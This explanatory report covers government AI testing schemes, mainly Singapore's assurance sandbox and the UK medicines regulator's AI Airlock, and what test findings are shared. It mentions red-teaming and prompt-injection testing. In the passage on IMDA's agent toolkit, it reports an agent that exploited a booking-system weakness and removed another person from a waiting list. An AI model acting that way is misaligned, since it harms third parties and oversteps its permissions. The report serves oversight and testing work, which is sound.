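# Government AI testing schemes in which companies share risks and fixes

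## What these testing schemes are and how information moves through them

Several governments run schemes in which companies submit their AI systems for testing and share some information about the tests. A company may share the risks that testers found and what it did about them, or only a description of how the tests worked. Some schemes cover ordinary business software, such as a retailer's customer-service chatbot, while others cover the most capable AI models.

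Junior doctors at Singapore's Changi General Hospital can ask a chatbot about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses, and an outside firm, Guardrails AI, tested the chatbot under a government scheme, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the scheme with IMDA. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a drug in a test like this one, who would learn about the failure?

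The testing firm and the hospital both learn about the dose. Whether anyone else does depends on the scheme's rules. Under Singapore's rules, which AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out for applicants, results stay confidential to the hospital and the firm. No regulator receives them unless one of the two asks for that and the regulator agrees. Participants must publish some details of the exercise, but "not actual test results". A second hospital about to introduce a similar chatbot could therefore read how the firm ran its tests without learning about the dose.

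### Models, applications and tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model designed to be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances.

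An application is a product or service that someone builds on a foundation model by adding data, software and procedures. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make the same distinction between "model" and "system" in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The model is the trained neural network, and the system is what results when a company adds a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters and puts the whole to a particular use. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. The deployer is the organisation that puts an application into use (here, the hospital), and the developer, often a different company, is the one that trained the underlying model. The tester is whoever runs the tests, such as a specialist firm, a regulator or a government institute.

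An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model or application can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have. Testers can carry one out before or after release. Much of this work is benchmarking or red-teaming. In benchmarking, testers run a prepared set of test cases and score the answers. In red-teaming, people or automated tools try to make the system fail; the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes red teams searching for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. A mitigation is a measure that makes a risk found in testing less likely or less harmful, such as a filter that blocks a chatbot's answers about drug doses when the chatbot has found no guideline to support them.

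Testing an application differs from testing the model inside it, as the public health chatbot in AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) shows. When someone asks a question aloud, a commercial service turns the speech into text. Other components mask personal information, filter harmful content and check that the question is relevant. A language model then rewrites the question as a search query, the application retrieves passages from a health website, and a language model composes an answer from those passages. Another commercial service reads the answer out. Any of these stages can go wrong. If the application retrieves the wrong passage, a sound model may well give a wrong answer, and a test of the model alone would miss the fault. A filter may also catch something that the model would have let through, so a weakness in the model need not show up in the product.

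IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends testing on two levels. Output testing checks whether the whole application's answers meet expectations, without examining its inner workings. Component testing examines individual parts, such as the filters or the retrieval step, particularly when the answers fall short of expectations.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that a hospital can tolerate far less made-up information from a chatbot than an office can from its internal helpdesk. IMDA therefore sets no universal pass mark, and each organisation has to choose its own threshold. AIDX, the firm that tested the health chatbot, graded answers from 1 (the chatbot does exactly what an inappropriate request asks) to 5 (it declines and directs the user somewhere safer). The firm warned that even an average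 of 4.9 could hide critical risks if nobody had decided what counts as safe enough. Outsiders would need to see that threshold alongside a published score to learn much from it.

Where the fault lies also determines who can fix it. A hospital can correct its own library of guidelines. If the fault is in the model, the hospital can add a filter or switch to another model, but only someone with access to the model's weights can retrain it. Other applications built on the same model may also have the problem.

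### Who does the testing

In one kind of scheme, a government matches companies with private testers and leaves the testing to them. Singapore, for example, pairs testers with companies that deploy AI. The government hopes to learn how to test applications well, and it can learn a good deal about that without seeing any particular product's scores.

In other schemes a regulator supervises the test, usually in a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement for testing a company's product. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial products, and gave participants temporary relief from certain compliance requirements (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act applies the idea to AI. A national authority oversees the work and explains what the law requires, the company provides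 its system, and technical experts from research centres or private firms may run tests. But Buscemi and colleagues note that a company may already have results from its own staff or a third party and want only legal guidance, so a "supervised" test may be one the regulator has only read about.

In the remaining kind of scheme, a government institute does the testing, often before the public can use the model (pre-deployment evaluation). The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models this way. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models tested by the UK institute between 2023 and 2025. The main argument for having officials do this work is their access to state secrets. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document under its earlier name, argued that only governments can run evaluations on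 national security questions, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Testing a model does not, however, give an institute the power to block its release. The trade association techUK (2024) said that the UK institute was not a regulator and that the decision to release a model belonged to its developer. The institute intended its evaluations to provide early warnings, not to certify models as safe.

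No census covers all of these arrangements, but the Datasphere Initiative, an organisation that studies data governance, has counted AI sandboxes. *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 90 in 39 countries, up from 31 sandboxes the year before. Most of the increase seems to come from a more thorough search. By the initiative's launch dates, 69 of the 90 had started by the end of 2024, 13 started in 2025, and 8 started in 2026, by May. The initiative classes 49 as regulatory, meaning that they support compliance or help officials learn what rules to write. Another 23 are operational and give companies data, software or computing infrastructure to test with, and 18 combine the two.

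The figure of 90 includes sandboxes that are not limited to AI, such as Japan's, which also admits blockchain and robotics projects. A sandbox's inclusion in the list does not mean that anyone outside it learns what happened inside.

### The path of a finding

Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong dose because it had retrieved an outdated guideline. News of this has to pass through several parties before other hospitals can benefit.

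The tester first has to notice the error. Testing firms often use a second language model to grade the answers, since people cannot read thousands of them. Participants in Singapore's 2025 pilot told AI Verify Foundation that these automated judges carry risks and need checking against human judgement. If the judge accepts the wrong dose, nobody learns of the error. If the firm spots the error but reports only an average score, the hospital may still not learn which answer was wrong or why.

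The company may or may not pass the finding on to the government. In Singapore, the finding stays with the company by default. In a European sandbox, the authority is already involved and is more likely to hear about it, though Buscemi and colleagues describe the feedback loops between developers and regulators as weak. When a government institute does the testing, officials learn of the finding first and have to tell the developer. The AI Security Institute describes this as part of its work with its American counterpart, in which both help companies find and fix vulnerabilities. In these cases, the developer can use the finding to change the model.

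Other companies are harder to reach. The ones that most need to know about a finding are those with the same weakness, and the hospital may not know who they are. It may not even tell the developer of the underlying model, who wasn't a party to the test. Someone also has to work out the general lesson and write it down. The exact question that produced the wrong dose is of little help to another hospital, but anyone with a similar chatbot would benefit from learning that old guidelines had stayed in the search index after they were replaced. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. The Datasphere Initiative lists confidentiality and liability among the worries that deter them from joining sandboxes at all.

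The public usually learns of results last, and usually in summary form. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the institute's report on trends as an accessible account of what frontier systems can and cannot do. Such a report can tell citizens a lot about where the technology is heading without describing any individual failure. Publication can also inform regulators and competitors directly, since a detailed public account reaches them on the same day as everyone else. Where a scheme keeps results from the regulator, officials may first learn of a problem from the published case study.

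### What there is to share

A company can disclose its method, its results, its mitigations or only the fact that a test took place, and it can disclose any of these without the others. Much of the confusion about whether a scheme is "transparent" comes from not specifying which of these it shares.

The account of the Singapore health chatbot test describes the method in detail but omits the scores. The test used roughly 500 benchmark cases, and its adversarial part used 14 attack techniques and another 700 computer-generated cases. The work took about four weeks, and the cloud computing cost an estimated 220.80 US dollars. Another health agency could copy the test without knowing how well the original chatbot did.

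Case studies can also report results in words, without numbers. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes an application that plays a patient so that medical students can practise their questions. The testers found that a student's tone of voice, warm or curt, made no difference to how the "patient" behaved, which is a shortcoming in a tool meant to teach empathy. They also found that the voicebot became better at resisting prompt injection, in which a user slips in instructions to override the developer's. That finding is informative, but the case study gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how much the voicebot improved or how well it now resists these attacks.

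The same account mentions mitigations but doesn't describe them, including what the medical school changed in its voicebot before the testers reran their tests. Fixing one fault sometimes created another, and the handling of English and Chinese became unstable after updates. A company that retests only what it has just fixed would miss these new faults.

A published test report doesn't always identify the company that deployed the system. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) names most deployers, but a few appear only as "Retailer" or "Multinational Insurer". The retailer's customers can read about the chatbot test without knowing that it is the chatbot they use.

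### Five questions for any scheme

Two schemes with nearly identical descriptions can treat the same finding in opposite ways. The differences come out in the answers to five questions:

1. Who tests? A private firm may hope for more work from the company whose product it examines. A government institute has no such customer to please, but it depends on the developer for access: the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with opening non-public tools and details of their safeguards to its testers.

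2. Who sees the results? It makes a difference whether a regulator receives the full record of failures or a summary that the company wrote.

3. What is published? The answer should distinguish method, result, mitigation and the fact of the test, since a long public document may contain only one of them.

4. Who controls publication? The company, the tester and the government may each have a say, and a right to withhold a passage matters most when the finding is embarrassing.

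5. What legal protection or benefit does the company get? The strongest protection would be a safe harbour, a legal promise that information shared in good faith will not be used against the company within stated limits. Many schemes offer something weaker. AI Verify Foundation rules out regulatory approval as a reward for taking part in Singapore's. In the EU's sandboxes a company remains liable during real-world tests, but it can leave with an exit report, a record of what it did and learned, which may later support its case in an audit. A company that expects a penalty for what it reveals has good reason to reveal little.

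## Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox

Under Singapore's current rules, the government sees test results only if a participant asks it to look. The first version of the scheme, the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, gave officials a larger role. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation opened it in October 2023. According to a client note by the law firm Rajah & Tann (2023), each use case would, where possible, bring together a model's developer, a company deploying an application built on that model and a third-party tester. Regulators such as the Personal Data Protection Commission would also take part, so that everyone along the supply chain could learn what the others needed.

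IMDA's *List of Participants in Sandbox* names sixteen organisations. Many of them make AI models or sell the computing behind them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stability AI. The others include the bank OCBC, the telecoms company Singtel and the testing firm Resaro. The organisers were still focused largely on models. Their draft catalogue of evaluations from the same period, available in AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, recommends a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before releasing a language model.

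In February 2025 the organisers turned to testing finished applications with the Global AI Assurance Pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains that language models had spread widely as personal productivity tools, but the larger benefits would come only when hospitals, banks and public services built them into their work, which would require more reliable products. Most existing research dealt with the safety of the models themselves. Because the pilot focused on applications, it did not involve the models' developers.

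The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven had reached only a limited group of users, and five served customers or citizens directly. The organisers published the lessons and case studies on 29 May 2025, and on 7 July they opened the standing Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which companies can apply to join at any time.

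By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The foundation lists 13 pairs in the latest cohort, which add up to 30 with the pilot's 17, so the total seems to include the pilot. If so, the standing sandbox added 13 applications in its first ten months. Changi General Hospital and the software company Fourtitude both returned after the pilot with a different testing firm, so they presumably found the first round worthwhile.

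### How a company takes part

A deployer starts by registering its interest with the foundation. Its AI application must be live or on its way to going live, and it must use a large language model or a model that also handles images or sound, although the organisers may make an exception for older image and video technology. The tests must examine the application itself, as the scheme doesn't cover reviews of a company's internal procedures.

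The last condition is that the test must make a "net new contribution" to what IMDA and the foundation already know. The examples AI Verify Foundation gave in July 2025 were AI agents, the risk of disclosing data inappropriately, industries missing from the pilot, and a scale of testing that nobody in the pilot had tried. The condition lets the organisers steer the scheme towards gaps in their knowledge, though a bank with another document-search chatbot might struggle to get in, even if the chatbot badly needed testing. Only three of the pilot's applications used a language model to direct an agent's workflow. The 2026 cohort included a hiring agent from impress.ai and an accounting application from Earlybird AI that relies on autonomous agents.

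To take part, testing firms must already sell AI testing, show that they can design tests and run them at scale, and understand the difference between testing a model and testing an application.

The AI Verify Foundation assesses the submissions and introduces deployers to testers according to their objectives, scope and preferences. It leaves the choice of partner to "commercial discussions" between them. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions, but the tester may charge, particularly if it has already worked for free in an earlier round. When the sandbox opened, the organisers were working towards giving deployers money to cover part of these fees, and one of the criteria was that the testing take place in Singapore.

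So the company under test may be paying for the test, and the foundation lists introductions to potential customers among the benefits for testers. This arrangement is common in auditing and doesn't show that any tester went easy on a client, but it gives outsiders who can't see the scores less reason to trust a favourable account.

The two companies then have up to three months to finish the tests and write the case study. They work on the deployer's systems or the tester's, because the sandbox supplies no software environment. IMDA's voluntary Starter Kit is the baseline. Participants can depart from it, but the organisers ask which parts they found irrelevant and why. They also ask participants who don't use the foundation's free testing tools why they chose not to. The organisers can use these answers to improve their guidance without seeing how any application performed.

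### What participants keep and what they publish

The deployer and the tester keep the results. Other Singapore regulators may take part, at least as observers, if they want to learn about AI testing for their own rule-making. A participant can decline to have a regulator present and still proceed. Regulators that attend aren't expected to say for certain whether the application meets their rules, and AI Verify Foundation doesn't grant regulatory approval.

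In return, participants publish limited details in a fixed format. AI Verify Foundation asks for seven things:

1. The industry and use case.
2. The technical implementation: the general architecture, the foundation model, how the application stores and searches its documents, any fine-tuning (further training of the model for the task), and the source of the data.
3. The risks the participants considered.
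4. The test design, meaning the set of tests chosen to assess those risks.
5. The test implementation: the methodology, tools and metrics, and the thresholds that separate a good result from a bad one.
6. Practical challenges, such as a shortage of test data, and how the participants dealt with them.
7. The resources and effort that each party put in.

In the sixth item, "mitigation" refers to difficulties with the testing, such as cost or access. The format has no field for the failures testers found or for what the company changed afterwards. The closest is the fifth item, in which a participant should explain its thresholds between good and bad results, but it can do that without revealing whether its application met them.

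Participants write their own account of the testing and submit it to IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which publish it. The rules for applicants contain no safe harbour, so a company's protection is that officials don't receive the test results by default. A company that asks to share its results with a regulator gives up that protection and is promised nothing in return.

### Colonoscopy summaries at Changi General Hospital

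After a colonoscopy, doctors decide when the patient should have another, based on details such as the number and size of the polyps and what the pathologist found. Changi General Hospital built an application that reads free-text colonoscopy and pathology reports and writes a summary with a recommendation based on American guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* describes how SoftServe, a digital consulting company, tested the application during the pilot.

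The application runs on PAIR, a platform that a Singapore government software team developed, and uses a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without a person verifying every summary. The hospital identified two risks: the model might extract a fact wrongly or recommend something that the guidelines don't support. An unsupported recommendation could harm a patient and expose the hospital to legal claims.

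A third risk was the hospital's method of checking summaries. The hospital had been scoring them with a popular open-source metric and worried that the scores didn't reflect a specialist's judgment. AI Verify Foundation uses this example to explain the weakness of such metrics. A standard measure of completeness may give every important claim in the source the same weight, but a summary that omits the number of polyps may be useless even if the rest is complete.

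SoftServe therefore split the task in two and checked each half. The hospital altered its prompt so that the application would list eight key facts in JSON, a format that software can read easily. Specialists had prepared reference answers, and SoftServe put these into the same format. It also wrote the guidelines as rules in the programming language Python, so that a script could work out the recommendation that follows from a given set of facts. The design had five tests. (An adenoma, which appears in one of them, is a type of polyp that can turn cancerous.)

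| Test | What SoftServe compared | Example of a fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | The application's facts with the specialists' facts | The application miscounts the polyps |
| B | The application's recommendation with the specialists' | The patient would return at the wrong time |
| C | The application's facts with each other | It reports no adenomas but gives a size for the largest |
| D | The application's recommendation with the coded guidelines | The guidelines don't support the recommendation |
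| E | The specialists' reference answers with each other | The reference itself contains a mistake |

SoftServe didn't run Test E during the pilot. The other tests used about 100 anonymised historical reports in a secure environment. The work took the two teams about 30 hours. Scripts measured accuracy for each fact and for the recommendation, so a second language model wasn't needed to grade the outputs.

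The split showed that the application sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which a check of the final answer would have missed. According to SoftServe, this happens because several criteria can lead to the same recommendation. For instance, a mistake about the size of one polyp may change nothing if the patient has enough polyps to need an early return anyway, but it could matter for a patient with fewer. SoftServe also suspected that the hospital had fitted its prompt too closely to the examples at hand, but left that for further investigation.

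The testing method also had faults. SoftServe's Python rules missed some unusual cases, and in other cases the reason for a recommendation wasn't clear from the guidelines. Specialists had little time to label new examples each time the hospital changed its prompt, and they found it hard to write a scoring guide that covered every situation. PAIR couldn't run the Python checks on its own, so routine use would require either substantial integration work or extra steps for doctors.

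The sample was also small for a tool meant to work without human checking. An application with a true error rate of 3 per cent would get through 100 reports without a mistake about one time in 20. The case study mentions validating 1,000 examples as a future step.

SoftServe and the hospital suggested several mitigations. The application could attach a confidence score to each fact and send doubtful cases to a person. It could also quote the words in the report that each fact came from, so that a doctor could check them quickly. The prompt could include more examples of medical abbreviations. They also proposed calculating how many expert-labelled cases the hospital needs, much as manufacturers decide how many items to sample from a production line. Readers don't learn which of these proposals the hospital adopted.

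The public version also leaves out the accuracy for each of the eight facts, the share of correct recommendations and whether the errors tended to bring patients back too late or too early. One aim of the test was to compare the new method with the hospital's old metric, but the public version doesn't give the result. For Test B, which bears most directly on patients, it repeats what the test compared but gives no results.

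The only performance finding for Test A is that extracting facts one at a time appeared "significantly more accurate" than extracting them all at once. The account says the one-at-a-time method was used for the reference answers, which it elsewhere describes as the manual work of the hospital and its specialists. If accuracy was measured against those answers, they would score higher than the application by definition. The figures might clear this up, but they are confidential.

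### A bank that kept its prompts from the tester

The case study of UOB's internal chatbot names both the bank and its tester, the professional services firm PwC. The pilot's main report names UOB in its list of applications but calls it "MNC Bank" in a table of evaluation methods, perhaps because the label was left over from an anonymous draft. Three of the pilot's 17 deployers stayed anonymous. The drug company MSD gave its name but kept its use case confidential.

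UOB's employees use the chatbot to answer questions about other companies from public documents such as financial statements and sustainability reports. It runs on Meta's Llama 3.1 and retrieves relevant passages before it answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* explains that because employees review the output before they use it, UOB and PwC judged the risks of bias and poor transparency to be low to medium and did not test for them. They concentrated on accuracy, completeness and robustness. Robustness here meant giving consistent answers to the same question asked repeatedly.

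For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, PwC counted right and wrong answers and calculated how often repeated runs gave the same answer. For questions that required reasoning, a language model split each answer into clauses and searched the source document for support. PwC counted a contradiction if a relevant passage contradicted the clause, and a hallucination, the usual term for material that a language model has made up, if the model found no relevant passage. The hallucination count therefore depends on how well the search works, because it would include true statements whose source the search missed.

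Changi gave SoftServe real historical reports with the names removed, but UOB withheld its exact prompts, employees' real questions and the answers its experts had approved from its tester, PwC. PwC instead wrote imitation questions about ten arbitrarily chosen companies and prepared its own reference answers, which UOB reviewed. Someone then had to copy each prompt by hand into a duplicate of the chatbot, because the bank worried about slowing other applications on the same infrastructure. UOB spent about 80 hours on the exercise and PwC about 520.

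The participants acknowledge that the results are only a proxy for how the deployed chatbot performs, so readers would have learned less from published scores than they might expect. UOB wasn't unusual. Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions hampered the testing of five of the pilot's 17 applications, in some cases by limiting access to the application itself.

### From case studies to guidance

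The pilot's organisers drew four recommendations from the 17 tests. Companies should work out which risks matter for their own use before they design tests. They should expect to create test data, since participants had trouble finding or generating it for 13 of the applications. They should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, as SoftServe did. They should use language models as judges only with careful design and human checks.

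These are sensible lessons, though some of the supporting advice in the AI Verify Foundation's report needs checking. In a guest article, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them would have only about a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take roughly 92,000. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, which can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones.

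Participants also told the organisers what they wanted next. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* groups their requests into four themes: more awareness and shared practice, common standards, accreditation of testers, and more automation. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable. At the time, two firms could test the same chatbot and report numbers that nobody could compare.

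IMDA responded first with the Starter Kit for applications built on language models. The consultation draft, open for comment until 25 June 2025, covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to make the application misbehave). The final version of January 2026 added bias in decision-making, a priority for the deployers of five pilot applications. It advises testing individual components as well as the whole application, which matches the pilot's third recommendation. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The proposed standard builds partly on the Starter Kit and is intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

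AI agents needed separate guidance because they take actions as well as answer questions. On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second testing kit, this one for agents, which draws on the sandbox's work, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Testers identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that was supposed to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only for the booking might have called this a success. Testers who follow the kit also check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports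 that IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On the same day, Ng announced the first five firms to pass the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists the criteria. Assessors check a firm's testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence.

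All five brands had tested applications in the pilot, and few other firms have comparable experience. As a result, companies whose work contributed to the guidance were also the first to pass an assessment based on it. Accreditation gives a hospital some grounds for trusting a tester whose past results it can't see, but it doesn't certify any application. An accredited firm's assessment covers the system as it stood on the day of the test, not later changes such as the updates to the medical school's voicebot.

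### Learning how to test without learning how often systems fail

The case studies give a good deal of detail about test design but very little about how often the applications go wrong. This gap matters most when the users are vulnerable. AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* covers a MangaChat chatbot that gives emotional support to young people, mainly aged 7 to 17. AIDX tested it with 1,070 benchmark prompts and ten methods of adversarial attack. It also varied the way a user might express suicidal thoughts, to see whether the chatbot's crisis response stayed accurate and consistent. The published account explains the scoring scales but gives no scores, so parents and schools can see that AIDX tested for the right things but not whether the chatbot responded safely.

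AIDX also checked whether the chatbot would agree with statements that contradict official guidance. AIDX reworded each statement up to three times, and a single agreement counted as a failure. The guidance included two IMDA documents, one of which was its code of practice for online safety. Under the sandbox's default rules, IMDA doesn't find out whether the chatbot passed.

The applications tested are probably not typical either. Companies volunteer, their product must be live or nearly live, and the foundation offers them a chance to "showcase" their efforts, so a company that knows its chatbot is poor has little reason to apply. Deployers also chose which risks to test, and in the pilot they left some high-priority ones for later because time was short. Average failure rates from this group would probably make business applications in general look safer than they are. Even so, a school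 choosing a chatbot would want to know how that particular one did.

The organisers accept these limits because they wanted to understand how deployers saw the risks, how testers turned those risks into tests and what both had learned. They hoped to use this to develop testing standards, build a market for independent testing and remove obstacles to adopting AI. AI Verify Foundation states that it and IMDA "sought no access" to the results. Scores do little to help develop standards while every participant uses different questions and thresholds. Some testers also worried about revealing too much about their own methods or their clients' systems, and the organisers took that into account when they wrote the report. Fewer companies would probably have joined if they had to publish their failures, although nobody has tried a more open version of the scheme.

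The design has worked for developing guidance. Within 20 months of the pilot's launch, Singapore had two testing kits, a proposal for an international standard and a group of accredited testers. The design has been less useful to people who need to judge a particular product. The organisers could help them without asking for scores by adding a field for the kinds of failure found and what the company did about them. The medical school and Knovel Engineering already reported some of this for their voicebot.

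## The UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for AI products that count as medical devices. When the MHRA (2025) opened applications for the second round, it compared the sandbox to a spacecraft's airlock because it keeps experimental AI apart from fully approved medical technology. Unlike officials in Singapore, who stay away from the test results, the MHRA helps companies plan their tests, discusses the findings with them and then publishes a report that includes many of the scores.

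In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and it is then covered by regulations from 2002. These largely assume that a device behaves the same way every time. But a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may change it after doctors have begun to rely on it. The MHRA therefore wanted to use real products to find out where the rules and guidance fall short. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) calls these shortcomings "gaps", which range from loose wording in a guidance document to a loophole in the law. A company that takes part gets expert advice and some influence over future guidance, but the Airlock doesn't assess whether the company's product meets the legal requirements.

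### Who takes part and what they agree to

The agency's partners in the pilot were the Department of Health and Social Care, the NHS AI Lab and Team AB, a coalition of the UK's approved bodies, which check higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. A governance board and a committee of experts advised on the tests. Their members included people from universities, a hospital, the data protection regulator and the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. All members declared their interests and signed confidentiality agreements.

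About 40 companies and institutions applied to the Airlock during two weeks in autumn 2024. More than three quarters had 50 employees or fewer. Two team members reviewed each application, looking for an innovative product that could benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and was ready for testing. They shortlisted nine applicants and chose five. One of the five went into administration and dropped out.

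Applicants that wanted to run their product needed their own data and test environment. The MHRA charged no fee, but told applicants in *AI Airlock pilot cohort* to expect to pay for their own studies. The chosen companies signed non-binding terms of engagement. The MHRA's pilot report doesn't reproduce those terms, so readers can't tell whether a company could veto a passage about its product. The report also doesn't mention a safe harbour.

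### From a question about the rules to a test

Each company met its MHRA case manager at least weekly through the winter of 2024–25. They began with a regulatory question, such as how a manufacturer should control the risk that a chatbot makes something up. They then collected the laws, standards and guidance that might answer it, typically 30 to 40 documents, and read five to ten closely. Meanwhile, they wrote a test plan with hypotheses, methods and a timetable.

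The tests took place in up to three settings. A "simulation" was a workshop in which regulators, clinicians, lawyers and engineers talked through a problem, without necessarily running the product at all. In "virtual" testing, the company ran its product on real or artificial data, on its own computers. "Real-world" testing put the product where doctors would use it, but kept its output away from decisions about patients. Four products completed the pilot:

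| Product | What it does | Question about the rules | One published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips) | Drafts the summary section of a radiology report | Can artificial radiology reports, graded by a language model, serve as evidence? | Two radiologists endorsed the model's accuracy scores in 105 of 140 judgements |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines | How should a manufacturer control made-up answers? | No hallucinations in 436 answers |
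| OncoFlow (OncoFlow) | Extracts facts from cancer records and matches them to treatment guidelines | How much should the software explain, and to whom? | Up to 90 per cent accuracy in extracting facts |
| FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI products in hospitals | What should trigger action when performance changes? | Readers at one of two sites agreed with the AI more often over time |

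### Observing AI in a hospital without affecting patients

Newton's Tree installed FAMOS at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, where it monitored software from Qure.ai and Annalise that looks for disease in chest X-rays. The study was retrospective, and nobody used the AI's output to decide on a patient's care. Newton's Tree recruited four people at each site to read X-rays alongside the AI's suggestions. A dashboard tracked image quality, the AI's outputs and how often the readers agreed with them.

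Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and worked irregular hours, including nights. In Leeds, three of the four readers were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and everyone worked office hours. The MHRA's executive summary presents the Glasgow result as over-reliance on the AI, to which fatigue and inexperience contributed. The case study in the same report is more cautious, warning that a single reader could have produced the trend. Its analysis was still unfinished.

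Even a firm trend toward more agreement with the AI would be ambiguous, since readers may have stopped checking or may have learned that the AI is usually right. Only a comparison with the correct diagnoses could show which, and the published account includes no such comparison and gives no agreement rates.

The finding of a regulatory gap is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on what happened in Glasgow. Existing guidance mostly covers what to do after something has gone wrong. It doesn't help a hospital decide how large a change in agreement should cause concern, or whether the hospital or the manufacturer should then investigate. The MHRA recommended guidance on both points.

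### SmartGuideline and made-up medical answers

SmartGuideline, like the chatbot for junior doctors at Changi General Hospital, answers clinicians' questions. It also refers them to the guideline it used. The hazard is that it could give a plausible but wrong answer. To reduce this risk, AutoMedica has the language model answer from retrieved passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, which Singapore's public health chatbot also uses. The passages came from national clinical guidelines and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines.

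AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o. Licensed doctors received clinical questions at random and answered them with one system or the other, without knowing which. Human evaluators then checked for hallucinations and omissions. An omission was a case in which the system gave no answer or wrongly responded that it lacked the information.

An early version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 413 answers, but it failed to answer 35 of the questions (8.5 per cent). Its safety rules were so strict that it struggled with unfamiliar wording, and it had no access to the medicines reference. AutoMedica added drug information and tested a newer version:

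| | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Omissions | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

Some omissions still depended on how a question was worded. The software could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but returned nothing when the doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

This system hallucinated less often than a general chatbot, and the difference is too large to be chance, but that is a fairly low bar for a medical product. Eight of ChatGPT's errors involved citing the wrong guideline, a mistake that a tool built around a library of guidelines ought to avoid. Zero errors in 436 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. Retrieval doesn't always eliminate hallucinations. OncoFlow also retrieves guideline passages, and its testers reported a hallucination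 rate of 3.4 per cent.

AutoMedica then scored the risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT received a 9 (high risk) and SmartGuideline a 2 (low risk). The low score is partly based on the company's view that an omission carries no clinical risk, since the doctor has no false information to act on. That view seems too generous, because a doctor who gets no answer in a busy clinic may guess or delay a referral.

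The exercise exposed two gaps in the rules. The project team identified 31 relevant documents, read six of them closely, including ISO 14971, and found little on how to detect or manage unpredictable output. It is also unclear how two sets of legal duties covering made-up statements interact. Under the device regulations, a made-up statement may be a failure to perform as the manufacturer claimed. Once it enters a patient's file, rules on the accuracy of health records under the Health and Social Care Act 2008 also apply.

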